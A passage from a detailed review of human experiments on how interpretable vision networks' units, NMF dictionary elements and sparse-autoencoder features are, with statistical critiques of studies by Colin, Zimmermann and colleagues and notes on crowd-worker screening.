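| II | ResNet-50 | Similar categories | 76.2 ± 1.6% | 85.1 ± 1.4% | 8.9 |
| III | VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1 ± 1.6% | 81.5 ± 1.5% | 4.4 |

As in the elimination control, the margins are probably somewhat too narrow. The team's significance tests are more conservative, and they also favor the elements in every experiment (p < .001, p < .001 and p = .01).

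If participants either know the answer or guess, a score of 76.2% means they knew it in 52% of trials, and 85.1% means they knew it in 70%. This improvement is larger than any from switching to a newer network in the nine-model study.

The second experiment is the most persuasive because the advantage of elements over units nearly doubled with similar contrast images. The advantage should have shrunk if participants had done better with elements only because the wrong answer was easier to rule out. The control was only partly successful, but the remaining problem would have to affect elements much more than units to explain the nine-point gap.

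### The advantage in deeper layers

In both networks, dictionary elements from later layers were easier to interpret than those from earlier ones. The correlation between layer depth and the score was 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16. For single units it was only 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Colin and colleagues conclude that the benefit of dictionary elements grows with depth.

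This is plausible, because later layers respond to more specific things, and many more of those have to fit into the available units. But the correlations don't establish it. By a rough calculation, a gap like the one between 0.38 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance with about 80 units, and even the larger gap for ResNet-50 is not significant by the usual threshold. Depth also explains only about an eighth of the variation in the elements' scores.

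### Why does ResNet-50 overtake VGG16?

VGG16 and ResNet-50 scored almost the same with single units (77.1% and 76.2%), but ResNet-50 scored higher with dictionary elements (85.1% to 81.5%). The team's explanation is that ResNet-50 spreads its features over more units, so testing single units misses more of what people could understand about it.

To support this, they measured how closely each element lines up with a single unit. They used a formula from the researcher Patrik Hoyer, in which n is the number of units and d₁, d₂ and so on are the element's weights:

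alignment = (√n − Σ|dᵢ| / √(Σdᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

In a layer of four units, √n is 2. An element with the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) is identical to one unit, and its alignment is (2 − 1/1) / (2 − 1) = 1. For the weights (1, 1, 1, 1), the alignment is (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0. The weights (2, 1, 1, 0) are in between. They add up to 4, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 2.45, so the alignment is (2 − 4/2.45) / (2 − 1), or about 0.37.

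The average alignment was 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The difference is statistically clear but not large, and neither network comes close to having one unit per feature. In a layer of 512 units, an element with an alignment of 0.40 is as spread out as one with equal weights on about 195 units, or about 166 units for an alignment of 0.45.

Low alignment can also occur without superposition. A layer with two units and only two features could store them as (2, 1) and (1, 2). Both features would have an alignment of only 0.18, even though the layer has no more features than units. Colin and colleagues describe ResNet-50 as having greater superposition in the revised manuscript, but in the abstract on their institute's publication page they more cautiously call its representations "potentially more superposed".

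The change in order is uncertain. ResNet-50's lead with elements was significant (p = .016), but the test appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .03. The team found no significant lead with units, but this doesn't show that the results for units and elements differ. Relative to VGG16, ResNet-50 did 4.5 points better with elements than with units. If the uncertainty is as large as the team's tests imply, this difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 2.

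Even if the change is real, comparing two networks can't show that alignment caused it, because ResNet-50 and VGG16 differ in many other ways. A more informative test would check, within each network, whether people gain most from the elements that are spread over the most units.

The experiment still weakens the conclusions of earlier comparisons. Automatic scores for single units had put VGG16 slightly ahead of ResNet-50, by 89.27% to 87.40%. Participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment also scored marginally higher with VGG16's units, so their result is about combinations and does not contradict the automatic scores, although Colin and colleagues say it does. Similarly, the nine-model study's finding that scale brings no benefit was for single units and may not hold for combinations.

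### Did the choice of elements favor them?

The team chose units without regard to how clear or active they were, but took the most active of ten dictionary elements. This was reasonable because a dictionary with ten elements for perhaps three patterns will contain useless ones. But it means the experiment compares a typical unit with the most frequent pattern found for it, which is probably clearer than a typical element. Someone who wants to explain a whole layer has to account for the other elements too.

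An element also explains only part of what a unit does. If a unit mixes cats and cars, people can correctly recognize its cat element without understanding its response to cars, and the comparison doesn't penalize them for that. To understand the whole unit, they would need to know several elements and how much each contributes. A fairer comparison of effort might give one group of participants a few units and another group enough elements to reproduce those units' activations.

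Colin and colleagues acknowledge that learning a separate dictionary for each unit is a limitation, and recommend testing elements learned from all of a layer's activations. They also used only one dictionary method and two convolutional networks. The same group has since used sparse autoencoders on vision transformers to avoid polysemantic units.

### Coherent images and correct explanations

Colin and colleagues define interpretability as visual coherence, meaning that people can recognize a common pattern in the most activating images and find it in a new one. NMF has a built-in advantage on this measure because it groups images that produce similar activations, and such images often look alike. Its high coherence therefore comes partly from the method itself, whether or not the network uses the group as a single feature.

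The team's importance check rules out elements that do nothing, but not elements that people describe wrongly. An element could pass both tests even if people mistake something that usually appears alongside its feature for the feature itself. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar point about learned features in vision models and recommends altering the features directly to see how the model's behavior changes.

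Looking only at a unit's strongest activations may also be misleading. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a unit's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its effect on the network, and that images producing lower activations often look very different from those producing the highest. The paper proposes describing each unit as a weighted sum of several concepts instead of assuming it has one meaning. The forced-choice task can't show whether elements avoid this problem, because it also tests them only at extreme activations.

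Another useful control would be a dictionary that reflects little learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar automatic scores for elements learned from a trained network and from one with random weights. Neither result comes from people in the forced-choice task or concerns NMF. But they show that elements can look meaningful without reflecting anything the network has learned, and Colin and colleagues' experiments had no condition that would reveal this.

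In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) describe the wider evidence on whether sparse autoencoder features are more interpretable than units as inconclusive. They point out that a dictionary can meet the usual mathematical goals, such as using few elements per image, without matching anything people recognize.

### Other comparisons with people

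One other human study compared units directly with learned combinations, with similar results. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, tested 22 participants on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They compared the units with the highest activation variance to the highest-variance principal components. For each unit or component, they chose image patches whose activations were closest to a series of points from low to high. Participants saw these patches once in order and once shuffled, and said which version changed coherently from left to right.

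On average, participants did better with principal components than with single units in every layer. However, a person can see that a row of images changes smoothly without knowing what the change means. High-variance components also span a wide range of activations, so the patches along them probably differ more visibly, which makes their order easier to see. The components also summarized the network more compactly. In one layer, 42 components covered 80% of the variation in activations, compared with 2,782 units for the same coverage.

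*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, included no experiment on participants, though it is sometimes grouped with this evidence. Dey, Taylor and colleagues themselves interpreted the images, and warned that this invites confirmation bias. They also built artificial edge filters that differed in three known properties: the spacing of the edges, their angle, and which side was dark. Independent component analysis, a relative of PCA, recovered all three properties. PCA missed the angle, and NMF recovered none. They suspected that NMF failed because it doesn't allow negative numbers, which makes it hard to describe a property with two opposite ends, such as dark-to-light and light-to-dark. NMF may therefore suit object parts in later layers better than edges in early ones.

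*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal et al., 2020) compared three ways of learning combinations of units in an experiment with 157 participants. It did not test single units. Participants saw an image with one area highlighted and chose which of five sets of example images it belonged to, so guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

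| Network and images | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF was significantly better than PCA in all three cases, but better than clustering only for Inception-V3. PCA reproduced the networks' predictions most accurately, but its combinations were the hardest for people to recognize. Participants hardly noticed that they did worse with PCA. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, their average confidence was 78.3% with PCA and 77.7% with NMF, although they were right about half as often with PCA.

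These results can't be combined with those of the AlexNet study to rank NMF above PCA and PCA above single units, because the tasks and networks are too different. But the size of the gap between NMF and PCA shows how much a claim about "combinations" depends on the method used to find them.

Random combinations of units are harder to interpret than single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used software to count how many different labeled concepts the 256 units in one AlexNet layer matched. When they replaced the units with random combinations by rotating the layer's axes, the count fell by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Training apparently gives single units some meaning that most combinations lack, although Klindt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features* that some combinations are more interpretable than single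 units.

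## How interpretable are the features of vision foundation models?

A vision foundation model is a network trained once on a very broad collection of images so that others can adapt it to many tasks, such as labeling photographs, outlining objects or guiding a robot. In *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) complain that researchers have put most of their effort into comparing explanation methods and very little into comparing how well people can understand the models themselves.

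In May 2026, Colin and colleagues published a comparison of how well people understand the features of four foundation models and two networks trained on labeled photographs. The features were learned combinations of units rather than single units. People understood the features of the foundation models less well.

All six models are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and compute a set of activations for each patch. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from labels. CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. ViT-S is the smallest, and the other five are about the same size.

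### Choosing comparable features

For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the final layer's activations for about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of elements, which researchers usually call features. The dictionary had ten times as many features as the layer had units, which came to 3,840 for ViT-S and 7,680 for the other models.

Human ratings support the choice of features over units. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people from outside the field rated a random mix of features and single units from a supervised vision transformer, without knowing which was which. They could rate each as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, and they gave features higher ratings in every layer. Such ratings are weaker evidence of interpretability than correct predictions. Raters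 found the middle layers harder to interpret than the early and late ones, so the results of Colin and colleagues may not hold for the rest of each network.

The team selected important features from each model, because a random sample could have compared an important feature of one model with a feature that another hardly uses. They chose one photograph for each of 559 broad ImageNet categories, showed the same photographs to all six models, and trained a simple classifier on top of each model. For each photograph, they took the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer. After removing features that are active on most images, they had between 545 and 1,305 different features per model, or nearly 6,000 in total.

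For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap of each photograph. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a photograph and records how active the feature remains. Areas that tend to be visible when the activation is high get high values.

### Clicking on a feature

In one task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they expected the feature to be. For example, someone who had recognized the feature as feathers would click on a pheasant's wing. There was only one photograph, so participants couldn't succeed by elimination as they could in the forced-choice task. The instructions also warned them that the feature might not be about the main object. Colin and colleagues call the resulting score localizability.

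To score a click, the computer makes a heatmap of the new photograph and works out the percentile p of the clicked spot, which is the share of pixels with the same or a lower value. It does the same for the heatmap's mean value, which gives p_μ. The score s is then

s = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If the mean is at the 70th percentile and a participant clicks on a spot at the 85th, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 · (0.15 / 0.30) = 0.75. A click at the mean gets 0.5, and a click on the highest value gets 1.

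Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level, but random clicks would usually average less. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land below the mean and average 0.25, and the rest would average 0.75, for an overall average of 0.40. In general, the average is 0.75 − 0.5 · p_μ, so random clicks score lowest on heatmaps with a small bright spot, where most pixels are below the mean. The scale therefore differs slightly between models.

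More seriously, the team reports no condition without explanations. They chose features that help a classifier name the photograph, and many of these features are probably on the object being named. A participant who didn't understand the feature might still score well by clicking on the main object. In the 2021 occlusion experiment, assuming that the network responded to the main object worked about as well as looking at the references. If this assumption is right more often for supervised models, it could explain some of their advantage. Colin and colleagues rejected the forced-choice task partly because its baseline differs between models, but their own task may have the same problem.

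### Describing a feature in words

In the other task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The team tested about 300 features per model, chosen evenly across the range of click scores. They call the quality of the descriptions "semanticity" and measure it in two ways.

Plausibility is how well a description fits the images. It is scored on nine squares of 96 × 96 pixels, each about a fifth of its image and taken from around the highest point of its heatmap. The score is the average cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the squares and its embedding of the description. Scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images of a different feature averages 0.19.

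Scoring with the squares favors descriptions that are more specific than the object's name. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 with whole images. With the squares, "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29 and "stingray" scored 0.261.

Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. People can agree on a wrong description, so agreement alone doesn't show that they understood the feature.

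### The supervised models score higher

The team recruited about 440 people and analyzed about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks. The table gives the median localizability (multiplied by 100), the median plausibility and the average confidence. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on ImageNet and how often it agrees with people about which of three images is the odd one out, where guessing would give 33%. Those two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a conference abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre about the click experiment.

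| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% | 50.6% |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% | 47.5% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% | 50.7% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% | 43.3% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0% | 40.8% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0% | 41.9% |

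All four foundation models scored significantly lower than ViT-B on both measures (p < .001). According to the abstract, every foundation model scored below both supervised models, ViT-B and ViT-S. This is true of the medians, but ViT-S leads CLIP and DINOv3 by less than one point on localizability, so the evidence for a clear gap on that measure comes only from ViT-B.

The supervised models lead more consistently in plausibility. The differences are small, but the scale is also narrow. SigLIP's median is 0.063 above the chance level of 0.19, a quarter less than ViT-S's margin of 0.084. Localizability and plausibility also rank the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, although the tasks have little in common.

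Only ViT-S and ViT-B allow a comparison of size. ViT-B's layers have twice as many units, and its features scored 5.7 points higher on localizability and about the same on plausibility. This favors the larger model, whereas the nine-model study of 2023 found no benefit from size. But the ViT comparison covers only one pair of fairly small networks. Colin and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between supervised and foundation models would persist at larger sizes.

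DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings but ranked last on localizability and second to last on plausibility. Although the differences in confidence are small, this result suggests that DINOv2's features, which other researchers have treated as a reference for interpretable representations, may look clearer than they are.

The choice of features may also have favored the supervised models. The photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the measure of importance all come from ImageNet, which tests the task the supervised models learned, labeling photographs. A foundation model may have clear features that matter mostly for other tasks. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that DINOv2 relies on largely different features for labeling images, outlining objects and judging depth. The most important features for outlining follow the edges of objects, and many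 of those for depth respond to converging lines, shadows or changes in texture. Colin and colleagues would have tested such features only if the features also helped with labeling.

### Is there a tradeoff with performance?

DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the most accurate models in the table, but neither is among the most interpretable. The team correlated the interpretability scores with performance on three tasks: labeling ImageNet photographs, dividing scenes into labeled regions, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. The correlations were −0.48, −0.54 and 0.12 for localizability and −0.60, −0.77 and 0.09 for plausibility, and none was significant. The team concluded that interpretability is largely independent of performance.

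Six models are too few to support that conclusion. Four of these six correlations are fairly large and negative, as we would expect if better-performing models tended to be somewhat less interpretable. Colin and colleagues also label them as rank correlations, but the values for ImageNet match ordinary correlations, which use the scores themselves instead of their order. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and localizability is −0.75. That is not significant either, since with six models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in magnitude, but it is far from evidence that the two are unrelated.

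The team suggests that foundation models may develop "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. The experiment does not test this. A feature could also score badly because it covers a large area, because the autoencoder failed to separate it from others, or because people lack a short name for it.

### Focal and diffuse features

Colin and colleagues found a much stronger relationship with locality, which is how concentrated a feature's heatmap is in a small area. They measured it by applying Hoyer's formula, which they had used for alignment in 2024, to the pixels of each heatmap. A value of 1 means that a single pixel has all the activation, and 0 means that every pixel has the same amount. In a heatmap of 10,000 pixels, a feature spread evenly over 100 pixels scores 0.91, and one spread evenly over 2,500 scores 0.51.

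Models with more focal features scored higher on localizability (a correlation of 0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82), and all three correlations are significant. The team's explanation is that people can see something definite in a focal feature, such as a part of an object, but have to guess what the highlighted areas of a diffuse one have in common.

They also measured how well each heatmap compressed as an image file, since scattered activation takes more space to store than a few compact areas. More interpretable models tended to have heatmaps that compressed better, but the relationship was significant only for agreement (−0.88, compared with −0.64 for localizability and −0.52 for plausibility).

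The design of the task may explain part of the link between locality and localizability. RISE heatmaps determine a feature's locality, show participants where to look in the nine photographs, and are then used to score their clicks. A small bright spot makes the task easier. Some features also don't correspond to a particular place in an image. Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 features for motion blur and for the lighting of a whole scene, in parts of the network that Colin and colleagues left out. People might recognize such a feature immediately but have no specific place to click.

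People can describe a feature without pointing at anything, so the correlation between descriptions and locality is better evidence. The plausibility score uses squares cut from around the peak of the heatmap, which suit focal features best, but the order of the models barely changed when the team repeated the scoring with whole images.

All these correlations compare the averages of six models. In the nine-model study, the local contrast of a unit's activations did not predict how well people understood that unit. The two results may be compatible, because many single units respond to several things, and a compact activation doesn't help people much if its meaning changes from image to image. Testing whether people do better on the focal features within each model would be more convincing, and nearly 6,000 features are available for this.

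DINOv3 might show that developers can train for locality. It scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, and Colin and colleagues credit a training objective that promotes local features. *DINOv3* (2025) explains that the relationships between image patches had deteriorated during long training. The objective, called Gram anchoring, counters this by keeping the similarity between every pair of patches in an image close to what an earlier version of the network produced.

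Gram anchoring preserves the relationships between patches, but it doesn't directly train features to cover a small area. DINOv3 also had more training and better-filtered data than DINOv2. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects of Gram anchoring depended on the model's size and on which earlier network served as the reference. It is therefore too early to say that Gram anchoring made DINOv3 easier to interpret.

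### Do models that see similarity as people do have clearer features?

Another possible predictor is whether a model groups images as people do. The odd-one-out comparisons test this by checking whether the model's activations imply the same choice people make. The three images may come from very different categories, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, or differ only in visual details.

For the broad comparisons in the THINGS dataset, models that matched people more closely tended to have higher localizability (a correlation of 0.84), plausibility (0.85) and agreement (0.85). A second dataset of broad comparisons gave positive but nonsignificant correlations of 0.6 to 0.71. For fine visual differences, none of the correlations was significant, and those for the NIGHTS dataset were negative. The team also compared the parts of an image that models and people focus on, and again found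 no significant relationship.

The evidence for broad similarity is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The rank correlation between localizability and THINGS agreement, again calculated from the table, is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. It is hardly stronger than the −0.75 for ImageNet accuracy, so there is little reason to treat THINGS agreement as a predictor of interpretability and ImageNet accuracy as a null result.

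Researchers can learn more by changing a model than by comparing different models. In *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) used a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on the human judgments in NIGHTS. They gave the click task to 119 people.

| Model | Localizability | Agreement with NIGHTS | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 71.2 | 86.8% | 84% |
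| DINOv3 | 78.1 | 87.8% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 with further training | 86.8 | 95.5% | 77% |

The further training raised DINOv2's localizability by almost 16 points, to about the level of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not differ significantly in this experiment.

Agreement with NIGHTS, which tests fine visual similarity, did not predict interpretability across the six models, but it varied little among them, from 83.5% to 87.8%. The improvement came after additional training that took agreement far beyond that range. The training also made the features visibly more focal, which may be why people could find them more easily.

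The experiment had no control in which DINOv2 received the same amount of further training on something other than human judgments, so the gain in interpretability may not have depended on the judgments themselves. Along with that gain, ImageNet accuracy fell by seven points, and the team describes the new features as visually less rich.

### Does a different heatmap give a different ranking?

The team scored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, another method that hides parts of the image, to check how much the click scores depend on RISE. The table also includes two checks on the autoencoders.

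| Model | Localizability with RISE | With HSIC | With RISE, stable features only | Variation the autoencoder reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 | 86.4 | 72% |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 | 80.2 | 71% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 76.4 | 73% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 82% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 74.3 | 90% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 69.8 | 80% |

Every score falls with HSIC, as expected, since participants had learned about the features from RISE heatmaps. The order also changes. ViT-S drops below DINOv3 and CLIP, and ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4. Colin and colleagues say the broad order survives, and SigLIP and DINOv2 do stay at the bottom. But the claim that every foundation model is harder to interpret than both supervised models does not hold for these scores.

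Both methods mark the parts of an image that a feature depends on, which are not necessarily the patches where it is active. In a transformer, the two can be far apart because every patch receives information from the others. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they named "despair". In one image it is most active on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills elsewhere cause the activation. When they inspected 100 features in each layer of a large CLIP model, they found such a mismatch for up to about 14%.

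Fel and colleagues found a stranger case in DINOv2. Some features are active almost everywhere except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, but become inactive if the rabbit is removed. A RISE heatmap highlights the rabbit, so a participant who clicks on it gets a high score, and "rabbit" may well count as a plausible description. But where the feature is active, it indicates that a rabbit is elsewhere in the image. Such features were among the three most important for several ImageNet labels, so the six-model study may have included some of them. If so, scores on both tasks would overstate how well people understood them.

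### How much depends on the autoencoder?

Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features if they start from different random values. The team trained a second autoencoder for each model and counted a feature as stable if its cosine similarity to some feature in the second autoencoder was above 0.5. Even by this fairly loose criterion, only about half of the features of CLIP and DINOv3 were stable, compared with 84% for DINOv2. Limiting the analysis to stable features moved the scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest, so unstable features don't explain the gap.

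The autoencoders also missed part of every model's activations, reproducing 90% of the variation for SigLIP but only about 71% for the supervised models. Colin and colleagues argue that this can't account for the results, because ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly the same percentage but differ in localizability. However, ranking the models by plausibility almost exactly reverses their ranking by variation reproduced, with only the two DINO models out of place. An autoencoder that reproduces less might keep the clearest patterns and leave out the confusing ones, which would make the supervised models look easier to interpret than they are.

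Using the same relative dictionary size for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) created pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. They then checked whether the matching features of CLIP and DINOv2 changed as they should. Larger dictionaries contained better matches for the details people had labeled, but those features often responded less reliably to the change. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate-sized dictionaries, and the best size may differ between models.

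### Does CLIP favor certain descriptions?

CLIP was one of the six models and was also used to score the plausibility of the descriptions, so the scores might have favored descriptions of its own features. To test this, the team scored all 4,470 descriptions again with six other networks that compare images with text. With each network, both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models. SigLIP's features ranked last even when SigLIP was used for the scoring. CLIP's rank was less stable, falling from first to third among the foundation models when a network called BLIP was used.

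All seven judges learned from images and their captions, so they could still share a preference for things that captions usually mention. If supervised models have more features for nameable objects, this preference would raise their scores. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the judges can't establish what a feature represents. But the supervised models led in plausibility under every judge, whereas ViT-S lost its lead in localizability when the team changed the heatmaps.

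## How costly and how noisy are human judgments of units?

Human answers are noisy and cost money, so experimenters have to choose between testing more units and collecting more answers on each. Colin and colleagues covered nearly 6,000 features in six models by collecting only one to three clicks per feature on average. The earlier nine-model study tested 84 units per model and collected 30 answers on each.

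### Planning the nine-model study

Zimmermann and colleagues began with a pilot in which members of their lab judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. Each person judged both networks' units, so differences between people could not distort the comparison. The networks' average scores differed by 10 percentage points, and the scores of individual units had a standard deviation of 15 points.

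The team's threshold for a practically relevant difference, 10 points, is the difference the pilot found, and they did not explain why a difference of 6 or 7 points should not matter.

They wanted a 95% chance of detecting a difference of this size. They set the significance level at 1%, which left room for five tests. A common approximation for the number of units per model is

n ≈ 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

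Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67. The bell curve gives z₁ = 2.58 for a significance level of 1% and z₂ = 1.64 for a 95% chance of detection. The result is about 80 units. The team planned to use a test that compares ranks instead of averages, because interpretability scores don't follow a bell curve. That test needs slightly more data, and their software gave 86 units.

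For a single unit, the team accepted a standard error of about 0.1. With a true score p and n independent answers, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 30 answers, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for a unit with a true score of 50% and 7 for a unit at 80%. If participants answer 24 of 30 trials correctly, the unit's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 91%. If people guess between two options whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 63% means they know it in about a quarter of trials, and 91% means they know it in about four fifths.

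The team thought workers could complete 40 real trials before losing focus. That would have required 86 · 30 / 40 = 64.5 workers, so they reduced the number of units from 86 to 84, which required exactly 63.

### Why 30 answers are not 30 measurements

The formula for the standard error assumes that the answers are independent, but the 30 answers came from ten sets of images, each answered by three people. If a set contains an unusually clear pair of query images, all three people will probably get it right, so the second and third answers add less information than the first.

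If r is the correlation between two answers to the same set, the 30 answers are worth only

30 / (1 + 2r)

independent ones. The team did not report r. In the occlusion task, people agreed on individual trials more often than chance would predict, so r is probably above zero here too.

| Correlation r | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error at 80% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.07 |
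| 0.2 | 21 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.13 |

Using more image sets with fewer answers per set would have reduced this problem without requiring more answers in total, but the team saved the other ten sets for a later experiment.

A model's average score also depends on who took part, because the same 63 people supplied all the answers for one model and one kind of reference image. An unusually attentive group would raise the scores of all the model's units. The published error bars omit this variation because they come from resampling only the units. If workers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of workers would add a standard error of 10 / √63, or 1.3 points, to the 1.6 points that come from the choice of units. The margin of error for the difference between two models would then grow from about 4.5 to 5.7 points.

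### What a null result can exclude

The plan allowed for five tests, but the nine models form 36 pairs. The table shows roughly how often the study would have detected a true difference at the strictest significance level of its correction for 36 comparisons, assuming the standard deviation from the pilot.

| True difference between two models | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 3% |
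| 5 points | 15% |
| 7 points | 43% |
| 10 points | 87% |

A nonsignificant result is therefore decent evidence against a difference of 10 points, but hardly any evidence against one of 5.

The measured difference and its margin of error are more informative than the significance test. If two models score one point apart, the true difference probably lies between −3.5 and 5.5 points, which excludes 10 but not 5. Widening the margin to about 7.4 points to account for all 36 comparisons still excludes 10. But for two models that score five points apart, the wider margin allows a true difference of up to about 12 points. The finding that scale brings no relevant benefit is therefore well supported for models with nearly equal scores, if one accepts the 10-point threshold.

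### Screening and filtering crowd workers

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited only Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. Workers had to live in one of six mainly English-speaking countries, partly to make sure they understood the instructions. The team also thought it unethical to offer the task where it would pay unreasonably more than other work.

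They then discarded a worker's answers for any of these reasons:

- needing more than three attempts to solve the practice trials
- spending less than 15 seconds on the instructions
- missing more than one of the five catch trials, which had obvious answers
- finishing in under 135 seconds or taking more than 2,500
- choosing the image in the same position in over 90% of trials

They collected answers to 133,310 trials and kept 76,000, or 57%. They discarded 10,570 only because a technical problem had let some workers take part more than once. The other 46,740, or 82% of the rejected answers, came from workers who had failed at least one of the checks above. The article gives the distribution of these failures only in a plot. The first public version of *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, from July 2023, contained somewhat fewer answers, but almost the same share had passed.

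These checks should remove nearly everyone who guesses throughout. A guesser has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five catch trials right, and about a 9% chance of getting all five practice trials right within three attempts. Fewer than 2% of guessers would pass both checks. The checks are less effective against people who answer the obvious trials correctly but stop trying when the images are difficult. If 5% of the remaining answers were careless guesses, a true score of 80% would be measured as 78.5%.

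### Does filtering bias the scores?

None of the checks used a worker's accuracy in the real trials, but the practice and catch trials are easy versions of the same task. People who are poor at finding a common pattern in pictures are more likely to fail them, even if they try hard. The published scores are therefore probably higher than the average person's would be.

Excluding participants who fail the practice trials matters less for comparisons between models, as long as the filter is about equally strict for each model. It could affect the comparison of photographs with synthetic images, because participants practiced with the kind of image they would see later. If the synthetic practice trials were harder, the people who passed them were a more capable group, which would have raised the scores for synthetic images. The filter therefore can't explain why people did better with photographs.

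The team included the rejected answers in the public dataset, so other researchers can check whether the filter changed the order of the models.

Colin and colleagues recruited workers for the foundation-model study from a different platform, Prolific, and kept 377 of about 440, or 86%. They required four correct answers in six practice trials, a perfect score on four catch trials, and a completion time within three standard deviations of the average. The share kept may be higher because the workers were better, but the checks and the task also differed.

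### Do crowd workers reproduce the laboratory result?

Before their 2021 occlusion experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether online workers would reproduce the results of the first laboratory experiment on natural and synthetic references. They tested nine of its units, one from each module of GoogLeNet. Each worker saw only one kind of reference and answered nine main trials, whereas laboratory participants had answered 45 for each kind. The team recruited 130 workers per condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

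The workers scored 84% with natural references and 65% with synthetic ones. Natural references also led to higher accuracy in the laboratory, but the gap among the workers was 2.1 times as large. With synthetic images, the workers answered faster than the laboratory participants and seemed more confident, although they were less accurate.

Careless guessing alone should have narrowed the gap between natural and synthetic scores, because it pulls every score toward 50% and lowers high scores the most. If 19% of the online answers were guesses, the natural score from the first laboratory experiment would fall from 92% to 84%, as observed, but the synthetic score would fall only from 82% to 76%.

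One explanation is that nine trials gave the workers too little time to get used to synthetic images. Another is that the original 82% was unusually high. If we start from the second laboratory experiment's scores of 91% and 72% and assume a similar amount of guessing, we would expect about 68% with synthetic images, close to the observed 65%. The online data may therefore be better than a comparison with the first experiment suggests.

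The replication cost $447, not counting pilots. An experiment with two conditions and a large expected effect is cheap, but comparing many models or measuring many single units costs far more.

### What the answers cost

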